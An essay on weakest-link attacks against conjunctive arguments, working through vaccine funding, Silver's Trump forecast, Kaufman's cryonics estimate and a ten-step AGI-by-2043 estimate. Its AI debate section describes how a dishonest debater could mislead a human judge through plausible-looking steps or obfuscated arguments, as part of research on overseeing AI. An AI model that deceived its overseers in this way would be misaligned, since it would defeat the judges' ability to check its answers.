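# Weakest-link attacks on conjunctive cases for long-shot research

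## How a chain of uncertain steps can be defeated at one step

A conjunctive case is an argument whose conclusion holds only if every step in the chain holds, where a step is a single claim or event. Most proposals for ambitious research have this form. Suppose a team wants money to develop a vaccine against a disease that has none. The immune system must be able to attack the protein the team has picked, and a vaccine must be able to carry that protein. The vaccine must protect people in trials, and it must not cause serious harm. A factory must be able to make it at a tolerable price, and enough people must agree to take it. If any of these six steps fails, the programme fails.

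An opponent of the proposal can therefore argue against it with little effort, by attacking the step that looks worst and leaving the other five unchallenged. This is a weakest-link attack. People use it against forecasts, grant applications, physics experiments and weapons projects, and sometimes they are right to. But it works, or seems to, against nearly every long shot, meaning a project that will probably fail but whose success would be worth many times its cost. Some long shots deserve funding anyway, and a little probability theory helps a lot in identifying them.

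### The arithmetic of a chain

The probability that a whole chain holds comes from the chain rule. For three steps A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

In a chain of any length, every factor after P(A) is the conditional probability that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps have succeeded.

The chances of successive steps can be multiplied together only if each one is calculated on the condition that the earlier steps succeeded. For example, any one card in a shuffled pack has a 1 in 13 chance of being an ace, so ignoring the conditions would put the chance of drawing four aces in a row at (1/13)⁴, or about 1 in 28,600. But each ace drawn leaves fewer in the pack, so the correct product is 4/52 × 3/51 × 2/50 × 1/49, or 1 in 270,725.

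In research, multiplying the steps' separate probabilities probably gives too low an answer more often than too high a one. For example, people are more willing to take a vaccine that did well in trials, so success in the trials makes the last step, uptake, more likely. If two steps each have an even chance when considered alone, but success at one raises the chance of the other to 0.9, the chance that both succeed is 0.45, rather than the 0.25 obtained by multiplying 0.5 by 0.5. Such errors are part of what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called the "multiple-stage fallacy", which is reaching a misleadingly low probability by listing stages and multiplying estimates for them.

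The whole chain is never more probable than its least probable step, however the steps depend on one another. No factor in the product exceeds 1, so multiplying by another factor cannot raise the total. The point also holds without multiplication, because the whole vaccine programme succeeds only if the factory step succeeds, so the programme cannot be more likely to succeed than that step.

People readily break this rule. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes an experiment by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) in which subjects could win $25 by betting on a sequence of colours from a mostly green die. Their options included red-green-red-red-red and the same sequence with an extra green at the front. 65% bet on the longer sequence, which looks more typical of a mostly green die but can't turn up unless the shorter one does.

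Tversky and Kahneman had already applied the point to planning in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), where they observed that an undertaking such as a new product "typically has a conjunctive character", and that its overall chance of success can be low even when each event is very likely (passage reproduced on the website Farnam Street). If twenty independent steps each have a 0.95 chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is about 0.36. People anchor on the high probability of a single step and so overestimate the overall chance, and the two psychologists traced unwarranted optimism about plans to this habit. This supports the opponent, because a defender's general impression of a plan is likely to be too optimistic before anyone has written out the steps. Once the steps are written down and assigned probabilities, it is much less clear whether the estimate is too high or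 too low.

### Who has to prove what

To establish the conclusion, the defender must support every step. The opponent needs one.

Policy debate, a school and college contest in which an affirmative team argues for a change of policy and a negative team argues against it, has this inequality in its rules. Snider's textbook *The Code of the Debater* (2008) says the affirmative must establish four things: a serious problem, a reason why present arrangements will not solve it, a specific plan, and grounds for thinking that the plan would work. A debating league's guide, MSDL's *Policy Debate*, lists three burdens and allows the negative to challenge any of them. Snider adds that if the negative exposes an incorrect hidden assumption, "the case that is built on it falls". His example is a school reform whose advocates promise better scores on standardised tests. If the tests do not measure learning,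 evidence that scores would rise no longer supports the reform.

The affirmative team has some compensating advantages. It chooses the problem and the plan, prepares its opening speech in advance, and speaks both first and last. It also benefits from a convention called fiat, under which both teams assume that the agency named in the plan would adopt it, so the negative team can't win by arguing that Congress would vote the plan down. Debaters agree to skip this step in the chain because otherwise many debates would be about little else. Research proposals have no such convention, so a reviewer can attack any step.

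The defender's burden depends on how the judge assesses the steps, an issue lawyers have debated for almost a century as the conjunction paradox. *Common Sense on Standards of Proof* gives the example of a plaintiff in a civil case who must prove two elements and proves one to a probability of 0.70 and the other to 0.60. According to that account, American law lets her win because each element is more likely than not. Yet if the elements are independent, the probability that both are true is only 0.42. By the chain rule, her whole claim is more likely than not only if the weaker element has a probability above about 0.71 given the stronger one. Schwartz and Sober, in *The Conjunction Problem*, think the paradox has little consequence. They argue that proof of each element is necessary for the claim, but that nothing in logic, probability theory or most jury instructions makes it sufficient.

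If each of the vaccine team's six steps has a probability of 0.7, every step meets a "more likely than not" threshold, but their product, about 0.12, falls far below it. That threshold suits a civil court, which has to decide what probably happened. It is the wrong threshold for a funder deciding whether to back a long shot, whether the funder applies it to the steps or to the total.

### Three complaints that sound alike

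Opponents of a conjunctive case tend to conflate the complaints that a step is false, that a step is doubtful, and that there are too many steps.

A chain with one false step has no chance of succeeding, so its expected value is zero however large the prize. If the immune system cannot reach the protein that the vaccine team picked, the vaccine will fail no matter how good the factory is. Faced with evidence that the protein is out of reach, the team has to rebut it or find another protein.

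Calling a step doubtful lowers its probability. If the other probabilities stay the same, cutting one step's probability by a third cuts the total by a third. Whether this weakens the case depends on the probability the defender had already given the step. If the team gave the factory a 0.7 chance of meeting its price, an opponent who says it may well miss has told them nothing new, because 0.7 already allows for failure three times in ten.

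A critic who complains that there are too many steps may accept each one but object that their combined probability is too low, or that the list is incomplete. Perhaps the team forgot that the vaccine has to survive transport in hot countries. More evidence for the factory step does not answer this objection. The defender can show that the steps support one another, so that the conditional probabilities are higher than they look, or argue that a low overall probability is still high enough.

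I think many such disputes go wrong when people go from "nobody has shown that the factory can do this" to "the factory cannot do this". An argument that was only good enough to lower a probability is then treated as if it had reduced that probability to zero.

### How low is too low

The break-even probability is the chance of success at which a project's expected value equals its cost. If failure is worth nothing and success is worth 50 times the cost, break-even is 1/50, or 0.02.

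Suppose success in the vaccine programme would be worth 50 times its cost, and each of the six steps has a 0.7 chance of succeeding if the earlier ones have. The programme's chance of success is then 0.7⁶, or about 0.118. It has an 88% chance of failing, but its chance of success is still nearly six times the 0.02 needed to break even. Now suppose an opponent persuades everybody that the factory step is only half as likely to succeed as the team claimed. The programme's chance of success drops to about 0.059, but it is still worth funding, with an expected value of about three times its cost.

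For the attack to succeed on its own, it has to push that one step below about 0.12, because the other five multiply to 0.168 and 0.02 divided by 0.168 is 0.119. The opponent must show that the team has overrated the step roughly sixfold. Other lines of attack need less dramatic findings:

| What the opponent establishes | Total probability | Against break-even of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; six steps at 0.7 | 0.118 | well above |
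| One step is 0.35 | 0.059 | above |
| Two steps are 0.35 | 0.029 | above |
| Three steps are 0.35 | 0.015 | below |
| All six steps are 0.52 | 0.020 | just below |
| The list omits five more steps at 0.7 | 0.020 | just below |

Slightly overestimating the probability of every step in a chain can inflate the overall estimate as much as badly overestimating one step. An opponent who concentrates on the weakest step may therefore miss the better argument, which is that all the estimates are a little too high.

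The vaccine team put its chance of success at 0.118, so it has already granted that the project will probably fail. Raising this as an objection doesn't answer the team's case, though it would count against someone who had promised success.

The arithmetic is also open to dispute, and its weakest input is the estimate that success is worth 50 times the cost. Defenders of long shots supply their own estimates of the prize, and a large enough prize will justify almost anything. If success is worth only 8 times the cost, break-even rises to 0.125 and the programme falls short even if no one disputes any of the steps. A funder with a limited budget also has to compare the vaccine with other projects, so clearing break-even may not be enough to get it funded. In the programme's favour, the team need not spend all the money at once. If the six steps cost the same and the team stops at the first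 failure, the expected bill is about half the full cost, which roughly doubles the expected return per unit of money spent.

### AI debate

The same difficulty has turned up in research on how to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum debate between two AI systems, judged by a less capable human. Each system states an answer to a question, the two take turns making short statements, and the human decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as something to test. If the claim holds, honesty is the best strategy, and training the systems to win should make them honest.

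The hope is that the judge will need to check only one disputed point. Suppose Alice, one of the debaters, claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a billion. No human judge can count them, but Alice can be required to give the count for each half of the range as well. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is also wrong, and her opponent, Bob, identifies which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about thirty rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test.

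Attacking the weakest link is the whole method here, and it is the right one, because each part of Alice's count is either correct or incorrect, and one incorrect part makes the count wrong. Irving and colleagues therefore let a debater win by exposing a single flaw, however many arguments the other side has given. They saw that this rule needs care when an argument combines several pieces of weak evidence, and suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that a weak point can be attacked only if the debater overstated it. Alice would write 0.7 beside the factory step, and Bob could not win merely by showing that the factory might fail. Irving and colleagues wanted experiments before anyone relied on this approach, since people find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

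Stated confidences help with a doubtful step but help less with a long chain. In a discussion of simulations that involve chance, Irving and colleagues point out that a dishonest debater could choose the random events so that a judge who inspects any one step finds it plausible, even though the final result is extremely improbable. The paper leaves open what form of debate would be natural for such cases. Later work ran into a further obstacle, which is that a debater can produce a dishonest argument that the opponent has no efficient way to refute. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem.

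Researchers have mostly tested debate on questions with known answers. In the original experiment, two programs revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that could not see the rest, and the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9% with debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests debate only in domains where somebody can verify the answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also scores judges by accuracy, which did not improve in a comparison where a single expert argued for one answer, going from 51.25% to 48.75%.

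There is no such score for the choice of a research programme, but making that choice is one of the jobs people have in mind for these systems. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a hypothetical debate-trained system that helps developers with "prioritising and designing research directions", though the sketch excludes questions that involve value judgements. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, is most worried about conceptual research, where experiments and formal proofs give little help and people have to evaluate the work by thinking about it. He notes that people disagree about which existing AI alignment research is any good.

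Waiting for the result does not help much either. If the vaccine team's estimate of a 0.118 chance of success is exactly right, the programme will fail about seven times in eight, so a failure is weak evidence of whether the funder was wrong to pay. A judge who gives the win to whoever finds a weak step would reject the vaccine. Nobody would then run the programme, so the judge would never learn whether rejecting it was a mistake.

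## Nate Silver's six stages and the naming of the multiple-stage fallacy

Unlike a funding decision, an election forecast can be checked against a result whatever the forecaster concluded. The name "multiple-stage fallacy" comes from one such forecast. In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who edited the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, published "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", on Donald Trump's chances of becoming the Republican candidate for president. As Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* retells it, Trump had to survive six stages, which Silver called the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver gave him at best an even chance at each. Multiplying six halves gives 1/64, or about 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's chance of the nomination at 2%.

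Silver argued against this chain without needing to find a weak step in it. None of his six probabilities seems harsh for a candidate who had never held office, but the combined probability is low because he multiplied six of them.

By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's figures for the last two stages implied a 25% chance. In early May Trump won the Indiana primary and became the presumptive nominee. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes Silver as saying of his own site's coverage that "we basically got the Republican race wrong".

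### How the product can come out too low

The first of Yudkowsky's three explanations is that Silver probably failed to condition on earlier success. A forecaster asked in August to picture Trump collecting delegates the following spring tends to picture him as he was in August. But if Trump is still collecting delegates in April, he has already won several contests and is a stronger candidate than he looked in August.

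A toy model shows how much this can matter. Suppose a forecaster gives Trump a 0.1 chance of being a strong candidate, who would pass any stage with probability 0.95, and a 0.9 chance of being a weak one, who would pass with probability 0.45. Trump's chance of passing any one stage, taken alone, is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.5, the same as Silver's figure. His chance of passing all six is 0.1 × 0.95⁶ + 0.9 × 0.45⁶, or about 0.081, which is about five times the result of Silver's multiplication. If he passes the first four, the forecaster should conclude that he is probably strong, and his chance of passing the last two rises to 0.68.

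So a forecaster could have given Trump poor odds in August and come close to the markets in March without contradiction. Arbital allows that a low figure in August may have been reasonable, and says the likely mistake was the 50% for each of the last two stages. That is an inference about what Silver had in mind, since the 25% for March comes from multiplying his August numbers.

Knowing the rule may not be enough to avoid the error, since Silver certainly knew about conditional probability. Yudkowsky suggests that people change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they live through one, so even a careful forecaster who writes "given that he has won the first four" will put down too low a number.

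The second explanation is that the list may include steps the outcome doesn't need. When Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quoted Yudkowsky's original list in mid-March, Yudkowsky thought that alternative routes had played no critical part in Silver's error. Trump later won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a convention fight, so he never had to pass the sixth. Arbital's version of the list cites this as an example.

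The third explanation concerns the numbers people are willing to say aloud. Many people are reluctant to call anything 98% likely, particularly if they have read about overconfidence. Anyone who will not go above 0.8 for a single step can be led to a low total just by splitting the same event into more steps. Suppose the event really has a 0.8 chance of happening:

| Steps in the list | What each step must be for a total of 0.8 | Highest total if no step may exceed 0.8 |
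|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.956 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.978 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.989 | 0.01 |

The event is the same in every row. A sceptic who wants a low answer has an incentive to keep adding rows, and may do so without noticing.

Some experimental evidence supports a pull towards the middle. In their 1974 paper, Tversky and Kahneman reported an experiment on 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. One group gave values that they thought the truth had only a 10% chance of falling below, or of exceeding. A second group saw the median answers and stated the odds that each exceeded the true value. If the groups had agreed, the second would have given odds of 9 to 1, but their median was 3 to 1.

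The second group was more accurate, because the first was badly overconfident and events it put at 10% occurred 24% of the time. The second group erred in the other direction, giving an average probability of 0.34 to events that occurred 26% of the time. An error of that size hardly matters for one step, but over ten steps that each have a 0.74 chance of success, rating each at 0.66 lowers the product from about 0.049 to 0.016, a factor of three.

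### Kaufman's cryonics estimate

Yudkowsky also criticized Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work for him, calling it an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example". Cryonics is the freezing of a dead person's body or brain in the hope that someone will one day be able to revive it. In *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities*, Kaufman (2011) listed the things that could go wrong in getting frozen, staying frozen and being revived, gave each a probability and multiplied.

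He had also worked out his break-even probability. Signing up would cost about $300 a year, and he thought he would pay at most $10,000 a year if revival were certain, so he needed a chance of about 1 in 33.

Kaufman replied to the first charge that his figures were already conditional, and a footnote to the 2011 post supports this. For instance, the figure for his cryonics company going out of business is the chance that it does so given that society has not collapsed. He granted that it is hard to fully imagine the earlier steps having succeeded, and called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously, but said he had tried. He thought it fairly unlikely that running a revived mind on a computer would cost too much, because a world that had got that far would probably have cheap, powerful computers.

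He had considered an alternative route, revival in the flesh instead of as a computer simulation, and put its probability below 0.1% because the chemicals that protect the tissue from ice are toxic. He conceded more on the third charge, because his first version had so many boxes marked "other" that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, though he had since corrected this. He denied being a motivated sceptic, saying he had wanted cryonics to work and had fixed his threshold before building the model.

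An exercise Kaufman ran in 2012 is better evidence than either man's account of his motives. On a bus back from New York, he and five others went through a list of 24 ways cryonics could fail, and each person estimated the probability of each failure given that everything earlier had gone right. *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (Kaufman, 2012) reports totals ranging from a 35% chance of failure, for a participant named Kelly, to about a 1 in 1,500 chance of success, for Kaufman himself.

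A long list doesn't always force people to a low answer. Kelly ended up at 65% for success, which required an average of about 98% a step, and she was evidently willing to give estimates that high. The other four put the chance of failure between 80% and 98%, so the length of the list may still have lowered their totals. But the list alone can't explain the nearly thousandfold gap between Kelly and Kaufman.

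Much of the gap comes from one step, whether present methods of freezing preserve enough of the brain. Kelly gave this step a 0% chance of failure. Kaufman gave it 95%, after reading a neuroscientist's comment that freezing irretrievably destroys much of the detail of the connections between brain cells. Other commenters disputed this, arguing that damage a neuroscientist cannot repair may still leave enough traces to work out what was there. The multiplication exposed this ordinary disagreement about evidence.

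Yudkowsky was unpersuaded, and in the comments on *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* he called the model a "bias-manipulating 'unpacking' trick", because people assign more total probability to failure when it is divided into more kinds. He added that he could make success sound almost certain by lumping the failures together and subdividing the routes to success. Another commenter calculated that people who never go above 99% for a step will give a hundred-step chain at most a 37% chance, while people who never go below 1% for an independent alternative will give at least a 63% chance that one of a hundred alternatives works, however poor each one is.

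A third commenter replied that dividing a plan into steps also has a benefit, because it counters the habit of expecting plans to go smoothly. The commenter proposed listing the separate ways to succeed as well as the separate ways to fail. Kaufman had listed only the ways to fail. He could defend that for cryonics, where he saw one main route to success, but it is a bad default for projects with several.

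### The "fallacy fallacy"

Yudkowsky went beyond correcting the three errors and recommended that nobody use staged multiplication, which he called "a doomed methodology". Some of his readers have responded by accusing others of the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the chain rule is false. The rule is an identity that holds for any events, so multiplying the correct conditional probabilities gives the correct answer however many steps there are.

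The countercharge is right about the mathematics, and Yudkowsky's list doesn't contradict it, because each of his explanations concerns either a wrong probability or a step that should not have been included. The remaining dispute is whether people make these errors so often, and so badly, that they would do better to guess the overall probability directly.

### What one election can show

Trump's nomination counts against the 2% forecast but doesn't refute it, since events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty. According to Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, Silver later wrote that his starting figure should have been 10 to 12%, which would have made the nomination five or six times as likely. The nomination is a fair reason to doubt this forecast, but a very weak reason to abandon the method behind it.

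The example is also subject to selection bias, because people write about staged forecasts that fail spectacularly and forget the ones that gave 2% to candidates who went on to lose. Yudkowsky offered one other example, cryonics, and nobody knows yet whether it will work. Kaufman asked readers for more cases of success or failure.

To support his view, Kaufman pointed to the conversion funnel, which web businesses use to predict how many visitors will buy something. They estimate the share who get through each step and multiply, and in Kaufman's experience this works much better than guessing the total. But a website can measure these conditional probabilities by counting thousands of visitors at every step, and there was no comparable data on campaigns like Trump's.

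On a rival account of what went wrong, Silver already held a low opinion of Trump, and the six stages were only a way of presenting it. Sam Wang, who wrote about election data on a Princeton website, argued that the data had pointed to Trump for a long time and that Silver went beyond them. Silver said that he had "acted like a pundit" and had not built a real statistical model. *Thoughts on Faulty Priors*, on the same site, blames analysts' attachment to the theory of *The Party Decides*, a book by political scientists about the power of party insiders over nominations, for making it hard for them to accept the polls.

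The two explanations imply different forecasts for March. If Silver's only mistake was to start too low, the fix is to raise his total to about 11%, which takes six equal stages of 0.69 instead of 0.5. A forecaster using those figures would have given Trump 0.69 × 0.69, or about 48%, once he had passed four stages, still well below the markets' 75%. To reach 75% after starting with equal figures in August, the forecaster also has to raise the last two after seeing the first four, which is Yudkowsky's first point. This argument assumes that the markets were about right, which one nomination cannot prove.

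### Experiments in which people overrate chains

Psychologists had by then spent four decades documenting what looks like the opposite mistake. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between gambling on a single event and gambling on several events combined. In one version, which Tversky and Kahneman describe, the single event was drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, which has a probability of 0.50. The conjunctive event was drawing red seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90% red, which has a probability of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. Most people preferred to bet on the seven draws.

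They also preferred the single draw to a third gamble, which was to draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, although the third gamble had a 0.52 probability of winning. The differences are small, but people chose the worse bet both times. Bar-Hillel concluded that people judge a compound event by the probability of its components, so they overestimate the chance that every event in a chain will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of several alternatives will.

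In stories the effect can be much larger. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman named Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second, which cannot be more probable than the first. The rate depends a good deal on the conditions. It fell to 56% when people were asked which statement they would bet on, and 36% of a group of graduate students with statistical training made the error on a rating scale. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports that modest payments also lowered the rate, and that letting people consult one another did so dramatically.

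Another of the 1983 experiments is closer to Silver's work than the Linda problem because it tested forecasts. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, estimated the chances of events in the following year. Some judged the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Others judged the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Adding the invasion more than tripled the estimate, even though both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone.

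Students did much the same with a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people. They gave a probability of 2.2% for such a flood anywhere in North America and 3.1% for one caused by an earthquake in California. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge the probability of an effect given its cause than the probability of both together, and that the higher conditional probability then raises their estimate of the joint probability.

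These results don't contradict Yudkowsky's, because nobody in either experiment estimated the steps separately and multiplied, as Silver did. Bar-Hillel's subjects knew the probability of each draw and judged the whole by impression, and the forecasters in Istanbul judged a whole story. Multiplying removes the error that comes from judging by impression, but an error in any separate estimate carries through to the total.

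A plan with ten steps, each with a 0.95 chance of success given that the earlier ones succeed, has a 0.60 chance of working. Someone who hears the plan described may think of the 0.95 and conclude that the plan has a 0.8 chance. The same person, asked to rate the steps one at a time, may cautiously give each one 0.8, which makes the total 0.11. The first estimate is too high and the second is too low, even though the person's opinion of the plan has not changed.

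Both errors come from confusion about what is being assumed. The forecasters seem to have used the probability of a rupture given an invasion as the probability of both events, which made their estimate too high. If Yudkowsky is right, Silver estimated Trump's chance of winning delegates as things looked in August, when he needed the chance given that Trump had already succeeded at the four earlier stages, so his estimate was too low.

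### When the label is an objection

Tversky and Kahneman's test for calling a judgement a fallacy is whether most people who make it would agree, after an explanation, that they made a real error which they would probably repeat, that the error was conceptual and not a matter of wording, and that they should have known the answer or how to find it. The multiple-stage fallacy has not passed this test. Silver admitted errors, but mostly different ones, and Kaufman accepted a flaw in his first version while rejecting the charge as a whole.

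The label has nevertheless become a standard reply to long chains, including a ten-step estimate that puts the probability of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%. Having many steps doesn't make an estimate wrong, because some outcomes really do need many things to go right. A critic has to say which number is wrong. They can name a step, assume that everything before it has succeeded, and explain why its probability should then be higher than the one given. They can also describe a route that skips a listed step and say how likely it is.

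The charge of middling numbers is harder to prove, since it concerns the estimator's habits. But a critic can check it by asking for a direct estimate that two or three neighbouring steps will all succeed, and comparing that with the product of the separate estimates. If someone gives three steps 0.8 each, which makes 0.51, and also thinks it 0.9 likely that all three will succeed, at least one of those answers has to change. The comparison doesn't show which, and Bar-Hillel's results are a reason not to trust the direct estimate automatically.

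The correction must also be large enough to change the decision. Kaufman's estimate in 2012 was 1 in 1,500 and his threshold was 1 in 33, so a critic who wanted him to sign up had to raise his estimate about 45-fold. Persuading him that freezing certainly preserves enough of the brain would have raised that step from 0.05 to 1 and the estimate to 1 in 75. The critic would still have needed to more than double the product of the remaining steps.

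## The ten-step estimate that transformative AI by 2043 is under 1% likely

In June 2023 the forecasters Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders entered *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* in an essay contest set up by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 at 0.4%, while the judges put it at between about 10% and 45%. Neither man was hostile to the technology. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI.

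The contest defined AGI as AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks" at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean systems already at work on a large scale by 2043 for no more than $25 an hour, including computing, a share of the training and any robot body, which they called "transformative AGI". This excludes AI that is as intelligent as a person but too expensive to run widely, and robots that can do most manual work but cost more than the wages of the people they replace. The two forecasters thought these lesser achievements far more likely by 2043, and they put the chance of transformative AGI by 2100 at 41%.

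### The ten steps

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production expands massively | 46% | 1.06% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
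| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The multiplication is correct, but the 16% for running costs is harder to reproduce. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. At an optimistic 2023 price for Nvidia's H100 chip, that much computing would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour, so the cost would have to fall by a factor of about 100,000. Part of that drop could come from better chips, and the rest from AI that needs less computing than a brain.

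They gave chips a 50% chance of becoming about 10 times as cost-effective, 40% for 100 times, 6% for 1,000 times and 2% for 10,000 times. They put the chance that AI would need no more than a ten-thousandth of the brain's computing at 20%, and added ten percentage points each time that limit was raised tenfold. The chance of a 100,000-fold fall in cost is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.06 × 0.4 + 0.02 × 0.5, or about 25%. Their 16% follows if every combination that lands exactly on $25 counts as a failure, although each one stands for a range of costs on both sides of $25. Replacing 16% with 25% brings the total to 0.6%, which is still below the 1% in the paper's title.

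The estimate would survive many other corrections too, because the sceptics are using the chain to support a low probability. An opponent who attacks a single step can at most prove it certain. Doing that to the running-cost step, the least likely of the ten, would raise the total to 2.5%, still well below the lowest figure among the judges. A weakest-link attack therefore can't defeat this estimate, and its critics have to change several of the probabilities or the list of steps.

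### Conditioning on earlier success

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about the multiple-stage fallacy. They conceded that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and asked whether they had missed parallel routes or failed to assume success at earlier steps when estimating later ones.

The estimate for chip production shows how they tried to use conditional probabilities. They thought production would be easy if AGI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips, but that the investment would be nearly impossible to arrange if it needed a billion. They gave this step a 46% probability, assuming that AGI was in sight and that companies were building factories and power stations far faster than in 2023. Sanders said in the online discussion of the paper that the figure would have been much lower without this assumption. A commenter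 objected that chip production and running costs are correlated, but conditional probabilities already allow for that.

Assuming that earlier steps had succeeded lowered some of their other probabilities. They expected governments to regulate more strictly if computers could think and talk, and rival powers to become more dangerous if one country had AGI. In Silver's forecast, a candidate who survived the early stages had shown that he was strong. A technology that gets through its early steps may also provoke opposition, so conditioning on earlier success doesn't always raise the later probabilities.

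They worded the steps broadly enough to cover many designs, so that the estimate would not miss parallel routes. The main exception was the claim that AGI by 2043 would run on semiconductor transistors, which they defended with a second, shorter chain of estimates. They gave a 20% chance that someone would invent a better device by about 2035, a 5% chance that it would then be more than ten times better, and a 30% chance that industry could scale it up in time. Multiplied together, these give 0.3%. A tenfold error in this figure, which readers who distrust long products may suspect, would have little effect on the overall estimate. If the true chance were 3%, and such a device guaranteed low running costs, the 16% chance of reaching those costs would rise to about 18.5%.

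### Steps the outcome may not need

Several commenters attacked the step about learning. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had argued that people take 20 to 30 years to learn complex jobs, largely by acting and seeing what happens, and that faster computers don't speed this up. An AI chef that learns from each soufflé before baking the next can't bake a hundred any faster than a human chef.

One critic replied that ten thousand copies of the chef could bake at once and pool what they learned. If that cut the time tenfold, it would be enough. Others added that once one system has learned a job, its owner can copy the skill to all the rest. Sanders agreed with most of this but thought that contact with the real world would remain a bottleneck, as it had for self-driving cars. He said he was open to a higher number, and that his co-author was more pessimistic.

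The critics had the stronger argument here. Whether AGI must learn faster than humans depends on when somebody invents the algorithms. Sanders accepted that learning time wouldn't be an obstacle if AGI already existed, but pointed out that AGI invented in 2038 would have only about four years to train. So the step is necessary only in some futures, and 40% has to be an average over invention dates that the paper doesn't set out.

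The same critic made a more general objection with an example from statistics. If five independent quantities are each equally likely to fall above or below average, their sum has an even chance of being above average, but the chance that all five are above average is 1/32. Calculating the chance that every part is high therefore greatly underestimates the chance of a high sum. This matters for AGI because good algorithms can make up for scarce chips, and clever AI can make up for clumsy robots.

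Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had used conditional probabilities. That doesn't answer the objection, because a correct probability that all five parts are high is still the probability of the wrong event. His point that they had considered a wide range of computing needs was stronger. The running-cost step does let efficient software offset expensive chips, and the critic withdrew part of his complaint about that step. The objection still holds between steps, particularly for robots, because how good a robot must be depends on the capability of the AI controlling it.

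Another commenter questioned the choice of goal. The contest's sponsors had said that their real interest was the existential threat that advanced AI might pose, and a superhuman AI could be dangerous even if it cost far more than $25 an hour to run and had no robots. Dropping the steps for running costs and robots raises the estimate to 4%, and dropping chip production as well raises it to 9%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had already distinguished a single catastrophic act by a superintelligent system, for which cost hardly matters, from the danger of AI doing ordinary work in bulk, and they took the judges to be worried about the second. Their reading fits the wording of the definition, but it means that 0.4% is not an estimate of the first danger.

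### Derailments and lucky breaks

Five of the ten steps are disasters or delays that the world must avoid, and no step accounts for events that could speed up progress. One critic proposed adding three that could put a world that had fallen behind back on schedule: an international race, scientific breakthroughs by an expensive AGI, and an investment boom. He gave each a 5% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, which raises the estimate from 0.4% to a little over 14%. With a 1% chance for each, the estimate is still about 3%.

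Sanders answered that he and Allyn-Feuer had not explicitly allocated any probability to such events, and that it was "very reasonable to do so". This was their largest concession, because even the 1% figures raise the estimate above the limit in the paper's title.

The critic's arithmetic is also biased, because it treats each lucky break as enough by itself to rescue any world that is off course, including one that is decades behind on algorithms, chips and robots. He acknowledged that, on the paper's numbers, knocking a world off course would be much easier than putting it back. The paper's 46% for chip production also already assumes unusually heavy investment, so an investment boom should not be counted again in full.

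The same critic argued that the paper's implied 62% chance of derailment is too high given its timeline. The paper's numbers give the five technical steps about a 1% chance of being complete by 2043, so if they are completed by then, it will probably be at the last moment. That would leave almost no time for a war or a depression to derail them.

Sanders replied that the derailments come before the goal. The technical steps give the chance of reaching transformative AGI in an undisturbed world, and the remaining steps give the chance that nothing delays it past the deadline. This is a good answer, and it makes the timing argument support the estimate, because a two-year delay is enough to make a project due in 2042 miss the deadline.

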